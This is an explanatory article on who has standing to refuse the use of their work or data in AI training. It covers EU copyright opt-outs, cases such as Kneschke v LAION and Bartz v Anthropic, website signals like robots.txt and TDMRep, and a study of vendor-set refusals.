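# Who Can Object When an AI System Learns from Someone's Contributions

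## What it means to have standing to object to AI training

Generative AI systems, which write text, answer questions and make pictures, learn from material that people mostly produced for other reasons, such as novels, holiday photographs, forum posts, software and recorded phone calls. A developer gathers very large quantities of this material to train a model, the mathematical core of the system. A contributor is anyone whose work, words, image or behaviour a model learns from, whether or not that person owns any rights in the material. Only some contributors can stop this use. An intermediary between them and the developer, such as a publisher, social network, employer or picture agency, often holds that power instead.

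A person has standing to object to AI training if they can make the developer leave material out, rather than only complain about its use. They can do this when using the material would break a law or a contract, or when a technical barrier keeps the developer's software from reaching it.

### From a contribution to a trained model

Standing to object to AI training starts when somebody publishes or records the material. An illustrator who keeps a drawing private has refused AI training about as effectively as anyone can. People whom others record, such as a patient whose doctor takes notes or a passer-by in a street photograph, do not have that option.

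Next, the developer collects the material, either from its holder under a deal or with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), released as a draft for consultation in July, divide this automated copying into choosing the sources, extracting the data, cleaning them, and structuring and storing the result. A refusal is easiest for the developer to honor while it is still choosing sources, because nothing has been copied yet. At that stage, the board wants developers to exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping. A site's operator can show this opposition through robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may fetch, or through a CAPTCHA, a test that only humans are supposed to pass.

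Whoever builds a dataset discards some of what a crawler collects. A German lawsuit has produced an unusually precise account of this stage. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a notice from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, describes how the non-profit association LAION assembled 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions. LAION took an existing American list of image addresses and downloaded the images in the second half of 2021. It then used software to check whether each description matched its image, and dropped the poor matches. The finished dataset contains the addresses and descriptions but no images. If a website takes a picture down, people who use the list later can't download it from that address, but those who already have the picture keep their copies. A dataset's keeper can also remove individual entries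 on request.

Training then turns the examples into numbers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training*, which appeared in a pre-publication version in May 2025, explains the principle with a toy model that predicts a company's sales from its advertising. The starting guess might be

sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000

and after the software has compared its predictions with past records and adjusted the two numbers to shrink the error, the model might read

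sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500.

Every past record influenced both the 50 and the 7,500, and neither number belongs to any one record. Removing last March requires recalculating both numbers without it. A generative model has billions of such numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training it on *Pride and Prejudice*, for instance, means having it predict each next word of a passage and adjusting the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. The process is then repeated on an enormous number of other texts. Image models learn from captioned pictures in broadly the same way.

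Refusing has little effect once a model has been trained because, as the EDPB concedes, current techniques can't easily delete personal data from it. Copyright gives objectors a few more grounds, because it applies to copies and the training process makes many of them. Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Office's report, lists downloading works, converting them, moving them to fast storage, and briefly copying them each time a batch is shown to the model. Each of these needs either permission or a legal exception. A copy may even survive inside the finished model. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled, in a case that the German music collecting society GEMA brought against OpenAI, that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights count as a reproduction. However, Förster (2026) noted in April that an appeal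 was pending and that one critic denies that a model's parameters represent any particular work.

### Ownership, payment, notice and the right to sue

Standing often goes with ownership, but someone can have either without the other. In the LAION case, the photograph came from the website of a stock agency with only a non-exclusive licence, so the photographer could still license it elsewhere. The Hamburg court of first instance nevertheless thought the agency could declare an opt-out, according to a panel discussion among lawyers and technologists in *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025). A person shown in a photograph usually owns no part of it but may still have rights under data protection law.

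Standing to object is separate from payment. A scheme can pay every songwriter whose work is used to train a model without giving any of them a veto, and a songwriter who successfully refuses doesn't earn a fee for doing so.

Being told about a use also does not give someone a say in it. EU data protection law requires organisations that collect personal data to inform the people concerned, but the EDPB accepts a public notice, together with other safeguards, if informing each person would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In one of its examples, a developer that gathers twenty years of social media and forum pages without direct identifiers may publish the information on its website. Another developer, which collects the recent posts of 5,000 people along with their names and email addresses, has to inform them individually. Few of the people whose posts the first developer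 gathered will see the notice, and people who do not know about the use are unlikely to exercise any right to object.

Lawyers use "standing" to mean the ability to bring a case, which this section calls legal standing to distinguish it from standing to object. Robert Kneschke, the photographer who sued LAION, had legal standing, but two courts dismissed his claim because they found that the law permitted the copying whether or not he agreed. A website operator, by contrast, may be able to keep a crawler out with a login page but unable to sue for copyright infringement over other people's pictures.

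### Opt-out, opt-in and deletion

An opt-in rule forbids training until someone entitled to permit it does so, while an opt-out rule allows training unless someone entitled to refuse does so. Rendle and colleagues' panel compares the two to online media, where Spotify needs permission before it uses a recording, but YouTube uses material unless the rightholder tells it not to. EU copyright law lets rightholders opt out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, through a reservation of rights.

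Copyright ordinarily works as an opt-in, so anyone who wants to reuse a work has to get a licence and prove that it exists. Under an opt-out, as Nottingham (2024) explains in *On Opting Out of Copyright*, the rightholder has to discover the use and then prove that the refusal was in place every time a crawler visited, which is close to proving a negative. Copies make this harder. The law student Rasin gives the example of an artist who blocks crawlers on her own website but has no control over the same works on Instagram. An artist also cannot approach every developer, as *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out. AI companies and their supporters, however, have argued in comments to the U.S. Copyright Office that an opt-out may be the only approach that works at this scale.

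Neither opt-in nor opt-out settles who is entitled to answer. Moving from opt-out to opt-in would force the developer to ask somebody, but that could still be the agency. The choice does change what happens when someone doesn't reply, especially where several parties hold rights in the same thing. Daan Archer, who built an opt-out system for music societies in Ireland and Finland, told the panel that clearing a single track involves the collecting society, the music publisher and the owner of the recording. If all three must opt in, any one of them can block the use by not replying, whereas under an opt-out the developer may go ahead if none of them replies.

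A request for deletion differs from a refusal because it comes after the material has been published or copied. It can target the published copy, the entry in a dataset or the model itself, with very different results. A developer can delete an entry from a stored dataset, but this does not change a model already trained on it. Rasin does not separate the two when he argues that no one can remove data from the training set once an algorithm has trained on them. A later model trained from scratch on the corrected dataset will not learn from the entry, unless another copy, or material generated by the old model, reintroduces it. For the model already in use, ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the data protection right to object "largely theoretical". Attempts to remove the entry's influence by changing that model's weights are called unlearning.

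### One photograph, four parties

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a passer-by in a European city. An agency licenses the picture, a travel website displays it, and a crawler copies it for a training set. Very roughly, this is what each of them can do under EU law:

| Party | Permit | Refuse | Delete | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer | License the copying, unless an exclusive deal has given that power away | Reserve rights against text and data mining, though not against research organisations | Her own copies; she can ask a court to stop unlawful copying | Copyright |
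| Passer-by | Consent to the use of his personal data, if anyone asks | Object to the developer's use of his data | Ask the developer to erase the entry, if he can point to it | Data protection law |
| Agency | License the picture to developers, as far as its contract with the photographer allows | Reserve rights as a licensee; keep bots off its own site | The copy in its catalogue | Contract; control of its own site |
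| Website host | Let crawlers in | Block crawlers or require a login | The copy on its server | Control of the server; terms for visitors |

Several of these powers are weaker than they look. The LAION case matches the photographer's row, except that the agency ran the website. Its site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg held on appeal that this was not a valid reservation, because German law requires reservations for online works to be machine-readable and Kneschke had not shown that a ban in ordinary prose was machine-readable in 2021. The court also found that LAION qualified for a separate exception for non-commercial research, which applies despite any reservation. The dispute is still open. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice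 looked ready in September to refer it to the EU's top court, and *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision.

The passer-by has stronger rights on paper than in practice. The EDPB lists pictures among the data that can identify a person directly, and states that the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent. But he has to learn that the picture exists and that someone has scraped it. He may also have to supply whatever identifies him in a dataset of billions, because a developer that does not need to know who is in its pictures has no duty to find out just so that people can use their rights. He may have no data protection claim against the photographer. In a ruling of 29 September 2026, which Albrecht (2026), in *BGH*, quotes at length, the Federal Court of Justice held that taking press photographs and passing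 them to publishers falls under the exemption for journalism, and it therefore refused damages under data protection law. The quoted passage concerns the press, so it does not protect a developer that later copies the picture for training.

The website host has no claim to the picture, but its choices affect everyone else's position. Leaving the page open makes the photograph "lawfully accessible", a condition of the EU exception for text and data mining. The host can also influence how regulators weigh privacy. In the EDPB's view, people who upload their data to a platform can reasonably expect developers to take it if the platform allows scraping and tells its users so, but not if it prohibits scraping. This reasoning applies poorly to the passer-by, who uploaded nothing and may never have visited the site.

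The four can easily want different things. The photographer may object to training on principle while the agency sells her pictures to a developer under a clause she signed years ago. The host may block every bot to save bandwidth, even if the photographer wants AI search tools to find her work. The passer-by may want the picture removed altogether, which suits none of the others. A crawler typically encounters only the host's signal, if there is one.

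The Hamburg appeal court had to decide whose objection such a signal expresses. Lawenda (2026) reports in *Who sets the consent signal?* that the court attributed the agency's reservation to the photographer, Kneschke, with the agency acting as a licensee within a contract. Kneschke did object, so the attribution matched his wishes. If he had been glad to see his work in the dataset, the same reasoning would still have treated him as refusing. Lawenda calls a signal that an intermediary sets on behalf of its users "delegated consent".

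Drawing on interviews, *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes a "reluctant data contributor", someone who would withdraw their data from training if they knew about it and had the choice. Interviews cannot show how many such people there are, but under an opt-out system their silence has the same effect as agreement. When only someone other than the contributor can refuse, it is unclear whose will the permission or refusal expresses.

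## Copyright: the owner decides, who may not be the author

EU copyright law lets "rightholders" refuse AI training. Most authors initially hold the rights to their work, but many then sell or license them to a publisher or agency, and people who create for an employer may never hold them. A developer that respects every reservation of rights it finds may therefore still train on work whose author objects, or exclude work whose author would have welcomed its use.

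### What Article 4 allows

The EU adopted its Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and the directive does not mention generative AI. Member states had to write its rules into their own laws, so a German photographer relies on section 44b of the German Copyright Act, the national version of the directive's Article 4. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the directive.

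Article 4 is an exception to the reproduction right, the exclusive right to permit or forbid copying. That right covers temporary and partial copies, including those a crawler makes. Article 4(1) allows copying for text and data mining, which the directive defines as any automated analysis of digital material that generates information. Under Article 4(2), whoever does the mining may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The exception covers only making copies and extracting data, not publishing the works afterwards.

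The exception applies only to works that are "lawfully accessible". The directive's preamble counts subscriptions, open-access publishing and anything freely available online as lawful access. Whoever controls access to a work therefore has some control over who can use the exception. A newspaper that moves its archive behind a paywall keeps non-subscribers from using the exception, even if it has not reserved any rights. A freelance writer whose articles are in that archive cannot put up the paywall or stop the newspaper from taking it down.

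Under the opt-out in Article 4(3), the exception applies only if the use "has not been expressly reserved by their rightholders in an appropriate manner". For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. The next section covers which formats qualify. Once a rightholder has made a valid reservation, the developer needs a licence. Neither a reservation nor a contract can override the separate exception for scientific research in Article 3.

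The directive never defines "rightholder", and it applies the exception to several different rights, including those of authors, database makers and press publishers. On a single news page, a reporter can therefore own the copyright in the text, a photographer the copyright in the picture, and a publisher a right in the publication as a whole. If only the photographer makes a valid reservation, a developer who copies the page still infringes her right. The directive gives less guidance when two people, such as an author and a licensee, have a claim to the same right.

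### How the power leaves the author

Copyright in work made on the job can belong to the employer from the start. In the United Kingdom, the employer is the first owner of what an employee creates in the course of the job, unless they agree otherwise. American law goes further and treats the employer as the author. German law doesn't let anyone sell authorship, but employers there usually acquire the rights to use what their staff produce. For software, an EU directive gives employers all the economic rights in their employees' programs unless a contract provides otherwise. A staff programmer who objects to AI training therefore usually can't use copyright to keep her code out of it.

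An assignment transfers ownership outright. A researcher who has assigned the copyright in an article to a journal's publisher can't opt the article out of text and data mining. The publisher can license the article to a developer without asking her, unless their contract requires it to ask.

Under an exclusive licence, the author still owns the copyright, but only the licensee may use the work in the agreed way, and the licensee can exclude even the author from that use. Which uses the licence covers depends on its wording. An exclusive right to publish a novel as a hardback and an e-book does not obviously include the right to copy it for training, so the novelist may still hold that right. Older contracts rarely mention training, which has led to disputes between authors and publishers, discussed in a later section.

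A non-exclusive licence only gives the licensee permission to use the work. A stock agency with such a licence can license a picture to customers if its contract allows this, but it has no exclusive right to enforce against a developer. The agency's ban on mining can be valid under Article 4 only if the agency is acting on the photographer's behalf.

An author and a licensee may disagree about training. If the agency has validly licensed a picture to a developer and the photographer then reserves her rights, her reservation does not stop the developer, who has the agency's permission and doesn't need the exception. She would have to change or end her contract with the agency. If instead the agency bans mining but the photographer wants her work in the dataset, she can give the developer permission herself if the agency's licence is non-exclusive, but not if it is exclusive and covers training.

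It is harder to say what should happen when neither the photographer nor the agency has licensed the photograph for AI training and only one of them has objected. The photographer may have put a reservation on her own website, while the agency's page, where the crawler finds the picture, has none. Article 4(3) refers to reserving the use of "works", which suggests that her reservation applies to the photograph wherever it appears. A developer would answer that it cannot tell from the agency's page what she has declared elsewhere. The directive does not resolve this, and the leading German case on reservations involved the reverse situation, in which the agency had objected on its own site.

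### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke, a professional photographer, put one of his pictures online through a stock agency. LAION downloaded the agency's preview image to check it against its description, although the agency's terms of use prohibited automatic downloading and scraping, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. Kneschke asked the Hamburg courts for an injunction against the copying, arguing that he had never agreed to it. His complaint concerned the download, not any model later trained with the dataset.

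The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024. *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the ruling as the first German decision on how far the opt-out reaches in AI training. The judges relied on the research exception, section 60d in German law, so they did not have to decide whether the agency's ban was valid. They discussed it anyway and leaned towards accepting a ban written in ordinary language, according to *AI and Copyright* (Grünecker, 2025), a law firm's summary of the case.

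On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal, but it considered the general exception that the lower court had left open. The judges accepted that LAION had copied the photograph without a licence from him or the agency. But they held that the preview was lawfully accessible and that LAION's check counted as mining, because whether a picture matches its caption is itself information. CEPIC's English version of the Federal Court of Justice's notice shows that the Higher Regional Court therefore did not need to decide whether training a generative model would also count as mining.

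The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht let Kneschke rely on the agency's ban because he had used the agency to exploit his pictures, according to its press notice, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025). But the ban was not machine-readable. He was bound by its wording and could not have corrected it himself, because it was on a website he didn't run. He would have lost even with a perfect notice, because of the research exception. The exception applied even though LAION let commercial developers use the dataset, because no company had a decisive influence over the association.

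This reasoning is limited because it rests on Kneschke's own choice of an agency to market his work. It would not obviously help an illustrator whose drawing a stranger had reposted on a website that bans bots. The court also only had to decide whether a photographer could benefit from his agency's refusal. It did not have to decide whether an agency can waive a refusal the photographer has made, or whether the agency's silence counts as his. The reservation failed anyway, so this reasoning did not affect the result.

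The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an agency report of the hearing, reports that the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that the case was only about building the dataset and confirmed that the download was a reproduction. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large quantities of data, whereas LAION had compared pictures with captions one pair at a time. LAION's lawyer replied that this was a textbook example of mining. Koch also said that the court must refer open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish gives 17 December as the date of the decision. If the court makes a referral that day, Kneschke will still be waiting for a judgment.

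The Hamburg judges did not need to decide whether training itself is mining, but the Munich Regional Court did when it ruled against OpenAI in the song lyrics case. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the court held that section 44b covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training material, but not the copying of works into the model during training. On this view, a songwriter doesn't need to reserve rights to prevent the second kind of copying. The rule is effectively an opt-in, because the developer needs a licence unless another exception applies.

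### Like Company v Google

A Hungarian case has brought the same question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Like Company, which runs several web portals, sued Google in Budapest over its chatbot Gemini. The company claims that Google used its articles to train the underlying models, and that the chatbot repeatedly reproduced them for users between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training. Maciej Szpunar, one of the Court's Advocates General (independent legal advisers), proposed answers on 3 November 2026. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

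Like Company is suing as a press publisher rather than as an author. It relies on Article 15 of the 2019 directive, which gives press publishers their own right over the online use of their publications. To qualify, a publication must appear under the "initiative, editorial responsibility and control" of a service provider. The right therefore goes to the business that runs a news site, even if freelancers wrote everything on it. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) addresses Like Company's status when he considers whether the Court can hear the case, and concludes that the Hungarian court's request is admissible overall. In his view, the right protects the publisher's investment in a publication and the way it expresses the news, but not the facts themselves.

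Article 15 does not take away the reporters' copyright. A publisher cannot use the new right against them, and it owes them a share of what it earns from online services that use their work. But the mining exception limits both rights. Article 4 does not specify what happens if a publisher reserves its right and a reporter who has kept her copyright wants developers to mine her work.

Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the two questions about training. There is no evidence that Google trained Gemini's models on these articles, and he does not consider training an "online use" of a press publication, which is all that Article 15 protects against. He discusses training anyway for completeness, but warns that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional. He accepts that training involves copying works, but thinks the mining exception generally allows this.

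That view conflicts with the Munich judgment. The Munich court would require a developer to get permission for the copies it makes during training, even if the owner has done nothing. Szpunar would let owners refuse only if they have made a valid reservation, which leaves everyone else's work available, including the work of people who have never heard of a reservation. He has to reconcile this with the three-step test in EU copyright law, under which an exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. He concludes that training passes, although he accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that training without payment would reduce the income from it.

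Google had argued that a publisher who leaves its articles open to bots has implicitly agreed to the use of those articles in chatbot answers. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Szpunar rejects this argument because Google uses the same bots to collect pages for its chatbot and to index them for its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may also damage its place in the search results.

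This part of the opinion is about the answers Gemini gives after fetching a news article. It doesn't protect silent publishers from training. Article 4 allows a developer to train on their articles without needing their consent, explicit or implicit.

For chatbot answers, he would let publishers sue if the chatbot circumvented an effective barrier, such as a paywall, to reach the article, or if its answer copies the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. He believes this leaves publishers in a "strong bargaining position", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news.

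Schrepel, who writes about competition law, disputes that conclusion. A party has bargaining power if it would lose little by walking away and the other side would lose a lot. A publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing its place in the search engine that brings most of its readers, while Google can answer the same question from another newspaper's article. Five competition authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020, and Schrepel notes that Szpunar cites none of them. He counts 34 points in the opinion that make a claim about the market. Eighteen of them cite no source, though he concedes that several are standard and that lacking a source does not make them wrong.

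The objection is convincing in Google's case because it starts from a fact that Szpunar himself relies on when he rejects implied consent. It is weaker for a developer without a search engine, since a publisher can block that company's bots without disappearing from Google's results. But even then, a small publisher whose news is available from many other sites has little to withhold. And a reporter who has given the publisher her rights takes no part in the bargaining.

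### Who can sue in the United States

American copyright law has no equivalent of the Article 4 reservation. Developers there mostly rely on fair use, a defence that courts assess case by case and that an owner cannot defeat simply by objecting in advance. An American author's main recourse is therefore a lawsuit. Under section 501(b) of the Copyright Act, only the "legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right" may sue, and only over that right. Someone who owns only the film rights to a novel, for instance, can't sue over the copying of its text for training.

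A legal owner may be the author, or someone who has acquired an exclusive right through an assignment or exclusive licence. A non-exclusive licensee cannot sue. The term "beneficial owner" covers some authors who have given up legal title. The report accompanying the 1976 Act gave the example of an author who had exchanged the copyright for a percentage of sales. Such an author still loses money when someone copies the book, and can sue even if the publisher prefers not to.

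Writers who work for hire generally can't sue either. Nancey Silvers wrote the script of a television film for a production company, which owned the copyright from the start. The company later gave her its claims against Sony Pictures over a similar film. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that she still could not sue, because she owned no exclusive right in the script.

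The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how these rules work for a large group. Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on their books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books the company had bought. But he refused to extend this to books it had downloaded from pirate libraries and kept in a permanent collection. The $1.5 billion settlement concerned those pirated copies. It did not establish that authors can refuse training, and it gave Anthropic no licence for the future.

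Membership of the class depended on owning the right to reproduce a book, as either a legal or a beneficial owner. Authors and publishers could therefore both belong to it for the same title. The book also had to meet all of these conditions:

- It had a standard book number (ISBN) or Amazon's equivalent.
- Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate collections, Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror.
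- Somebody had registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The registration came before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, but the final list contained only about 482,000 works. Duplicates and the registration rules each explain part of the difference. The rules follow the Copyright Act, under which an owner who registers too late usually cannot claim statutory damages, the fixed sums a court can award without proof of loss. Publishers often handle registration, so an author could be left out because a publisher had never filed the form. Many foreign books were also missing, because authors elsewhere own their copyright without registering it and may have had no reason to register in the United States.

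The fund came to roughly $3,000 per work before lawyers' fees and costs. When an author and publisher both had rights in a trade or university press book, they split the money equally by default, but they could claim a different split if their contract provided for one. Contracts vary more in educational publishing, so claimants there had to state the shares themselves. An author who had recovered all the rights could claim the whole amount, while someone who had written a book for hire could claim nothing. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026. Owners who ignored the notices stayed in the class and lost their claims over the pirated copies.

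### The Getty contributors

The English courts have considered whether a picture agency could act for tens of thousands of photographers. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, accusing it of training the image generator Stable Diffusion on millions of Getty's pictures. Getty had exclusive licences from about 50,000 outside photographers, who owned many of these pictures. English law lets an exclusive licensee sue, but if the owner could sue over the same infringement, the licensee normally has to bring the owner into the case or get the court's permission to continue alone.

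To avoid adding all the copyright owners to the case, the claimants proposed that one of them, a photographer's company called Thomas M. Barwick Inc., represent the rest. English procedure allows a representative claim if everyone in the group has the same interest in it. In January 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused. The claimants had defined the group as the owners of exclusively licensed works whose copyright Stability had infringed, so no one could know who belonged to it until the court had decided the infringement claim. There was also no reliable list of the contributors whose pictures Stability had used in training. On the evidence she had, the judge also refused to let the claim go ahead without the other owners, partly because Stability might later have faced separate claims from them.

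Getty could still pursue its own case, but at trial it dropped the claim about training because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. The judge's refusal did not take away any contributor's copyright, so each could in principle still sue. But a photographer suing alone would have to show that Stability had copied her pictures, and would probably spend far more on lawyers than a licence for them would have cost.

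## Website signals: who sets the refusal that crawlers read

Under EU copyright law, a rightholder can refuse text and data mining without suing anyone. For online material, a line or two of text that crawlers can process may be enough. But only whoever runs the website can use most of the formats for this refusal, and many website operators leave that text to their software supplier.

### Three ways to write a refusal

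The oldest format is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. Each group of lines names a crawler and lists the parts of the site that it should stay out of. To keep out GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training material, an operator writes:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. This rule is about fetching pages, so it amounts to a refusal of training only because OpenAI has said what GPTBot is for. Other developers' crawlers need entries of their own, and an operator can't name a crawler she has never heard of. She could tell all crawlers to stay away, but that would include the ones search engines use. The file is also only a request, which a crawler can ignore.

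French publishers developed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) through a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium. It expresses the reservation in Article 4 of the copyright directive directly:

```
tdm-reservation: 1
```

The server can send this line with every page, or the operator can put an equivalent in the page's code or in a separate file. The line doesn't name a crawler, so it also applies to developers the operator doesn't know about. Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, a commentary from a technology industry association, argues that TDMRep adds nothing to robots.txt. That is hard to accept, because a standard robots.txt file can't specify which uses of a page are allowed. The commentary is more persuasive about conflicts between the two. If a site uses TDMRep to reserve all mining rights but its robots.txt allows GPTBot, OpenAI can't tell which instruction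 the operator meant it to follow.

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other people's websites, introduced Content Signals in September 2025. They add a line about uses to robots.txt:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

A third signal, ai-input, covers giving a page to a trained model to use in answering a question. *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) quotes the statement accompanying these signals, which declares any restriction to be an express reservation under Article 4. Cloudflare lets anyone use the format, but it alone controls what the terms mean.

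In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced support for a fourth format, a shared training opt-out (Cooper 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the proposal, which puts a purpose in the "User-agent" line in place of a crawler's name, so one entry could reach every participating developer. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI describes the effort as voluntary and promises to implement it "in the coming months".

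The change also disadvantages operators who don't follow such news. Microsoft currently treats two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that sites relying on these tags will lose that opt-out on 1 March 2027 unless they switch. Some sites will then become available for training even though their operators never decided to allow it.

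Courts disagree about which formats make a valid reservation. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) explains that the Hamburg appeal court in the LAION case required a reservation that software can interpret, not just read, so that it can exclude the material automatically. The court applied this test to the technology of 2021, so a ban in ordinary prose might pass today because language models can now interpret one. In October 2025, a Danish court accepted a prose ban on a public web page. Lawenda notes that an Amsterdam court, by contrast, found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. An operator who blocks only GPTBot may therefore have no valid reservation against other developers.

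### Signals on an address and signals in a work

All of these formats attach the refusal to the web address of a site, folder or page. Only someone who controls the server or the page template can set it. Guest authors and forum users supply only the text that appears in the body of a page. If a forum user types "Disallow: /" in a post, no crawler will treat it as an instruction. The operator could exclude the page for him, but this would also exclude everyone else's posts in the thread. Both may own the copyright in what they wrote and still have no way to signal that to a crawler.

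A signal set for a web address also covers only the copies at that address. When someone reposts a photograph on another site, the crawler reads that site's robots.txt instead. Photographers have therefore long wanted signals that attach to the work. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, helped create a "Data Mining" field for photo metadata, the descriptive information inside the image file. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, has asked the European Commission to recognise this field because it travels with the image.

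A signal stored in a file's metadata is often lost. Many platforms remove metadata when they compress an upload, and anyone can edit what remains. The Disruptive Competition Project adds that metadata can't be kept up to date as copyrights are sold, so two copies of the same picture may carry contradictory signals. The project speaks for an industry that would have to check these signals, but supporters of putting signals in works also concede that metadata gets lost.

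Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* recommends fingerprints, which are short codes that software computes from a file's content. A compressed or slightly cropped copy produces a code similar enough to match. A photographer would enter the code in a public registry along with her refusal, and a developer would compute the code of each image and look it up before training. Her refusal could then apply to copies on websites she had never visited, and if she changed her mind, she would only have to update the registry.

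The developer has to obtain a copy before it can make this check, whereas robots.txt can stop the download. A registry also suits a photographer with a catalogue much better than someone who has written 4,000 forum comments. *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, a notice from Greece's copyright office (OPI), summarises a feasibility study that the European Commission has published on such a registry. The study recommends a registry to complement existing formats, and the Commission is still considering what to do next.

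### Who wrote the refusals on 3.4 million sites

A website operator may never have looked at her own robots.txt, because shop software, hosting companies and Cloudflare can all write the file for their customers. Lawenda has measured how many refusals of AI training are delegated to providers in this way.

He started with lists of domains drawn from recent crawls by Common Crawl, an organisation whose web archive is a major source of training data. In October 2026 he visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on those lists, plus some additional Polish ones. Of the 3,445,751 sites he could reach, 45,837 (1.3%) refused AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

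A site counted as refusing if its robots.txt shut a known AI crawler out of the whole site, or if it carried "ai-train=no", a TDMRep reservation or a similar tag. Lawenda also counted plain-language statements in robots.txt and two related files. He left out sites that block all crawlers, because such a rule does not mention AI use. In every country, more than 93% of refusals relied mainly on robots.txt rules or Content Signals. TDMRep, the format closest to the wording of the law, never exceeded 1.73%.

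To find out who had set each refusal, he compared the files with one another and with templates from known vendors, and sorted them into four groups:

- **Vendor default:** the file matches a template that contains the refusal unless the owner changes it.
- **Vendor option:** the file matches a template in which the owner has to switch the refusal on.
- **Shared file:** it matches no template but is identical, byte for byte, to the file on at least one other refusing site. A plugin or a copied list could explain this.
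- **Individual file:** everything else.

He used vendors' help pages and archived files to establish whether a setting was on or off by default. For Shoptet, which hosts online shops, he also had a trial shop from 5 November 2026, where the option to refuse training was already selected.

Platform and hosting company defaults set 78% of the refusals on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, but only 15% to 20% on the Polish, Hungarian and German lists. Individual files were the largest group on those three lists, at 42% in Poland, 51% in Hungary and 58% in Germany. Owners probably did not write all of these files themselves, because 43% of the individual files looked computer-generated.

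The vendors' own customers provide the clearest comparison:

| Vendor and setting | What the owner has to do | Share of the vendor's sites with the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish shops | Switch it off | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Czech shops | Switch it off | 60.3% |
| Shoptet, Slovak shops | Switch it off | 62.4% |
| Shoptet, Hungarian shops | Switch it off | 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt | Switch it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
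| Squarespace's AI setting | Switch it on | 0.19% |

Polish shopkeepers are unlikely to object to AI training hundreds of times as often as Squarespace customers. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the default, because the shops and the other sites differ in many ways, but differences between the customers alone would have to be enormous to produce such a gap.

#### The Czech Republic without Shoptet

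Out of every 10,000 Czech sites on the list, about 382 refuse AI training. Shoptet's template accounts for 78% of them, or roughly 298 sites. If none of those shops would have refused without it, 84 sites are left:

3.82% × (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.84%

The Czech Republic then looks much like its neighbours. In a statistical model that accounts for each site's platform, the gap between the Czech and German rates shrinks from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33. Slovakia has the same pattern under a differently worded law, because Shoptet serves both markets.

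The refusals are also very recent. Lawenda looked up 25 Shoptet shops in Common Crawl's archive and found that the line first appeared on 23 of them between a capture in mid-August 2026 and another in the first half of September. If these shops are typical, most of the Czech refusals he counted did not exist in July. Anyone tracking the national rate would have seen it more than quadruple within weeks and might have attributed the rise to growing hostility towards AI.

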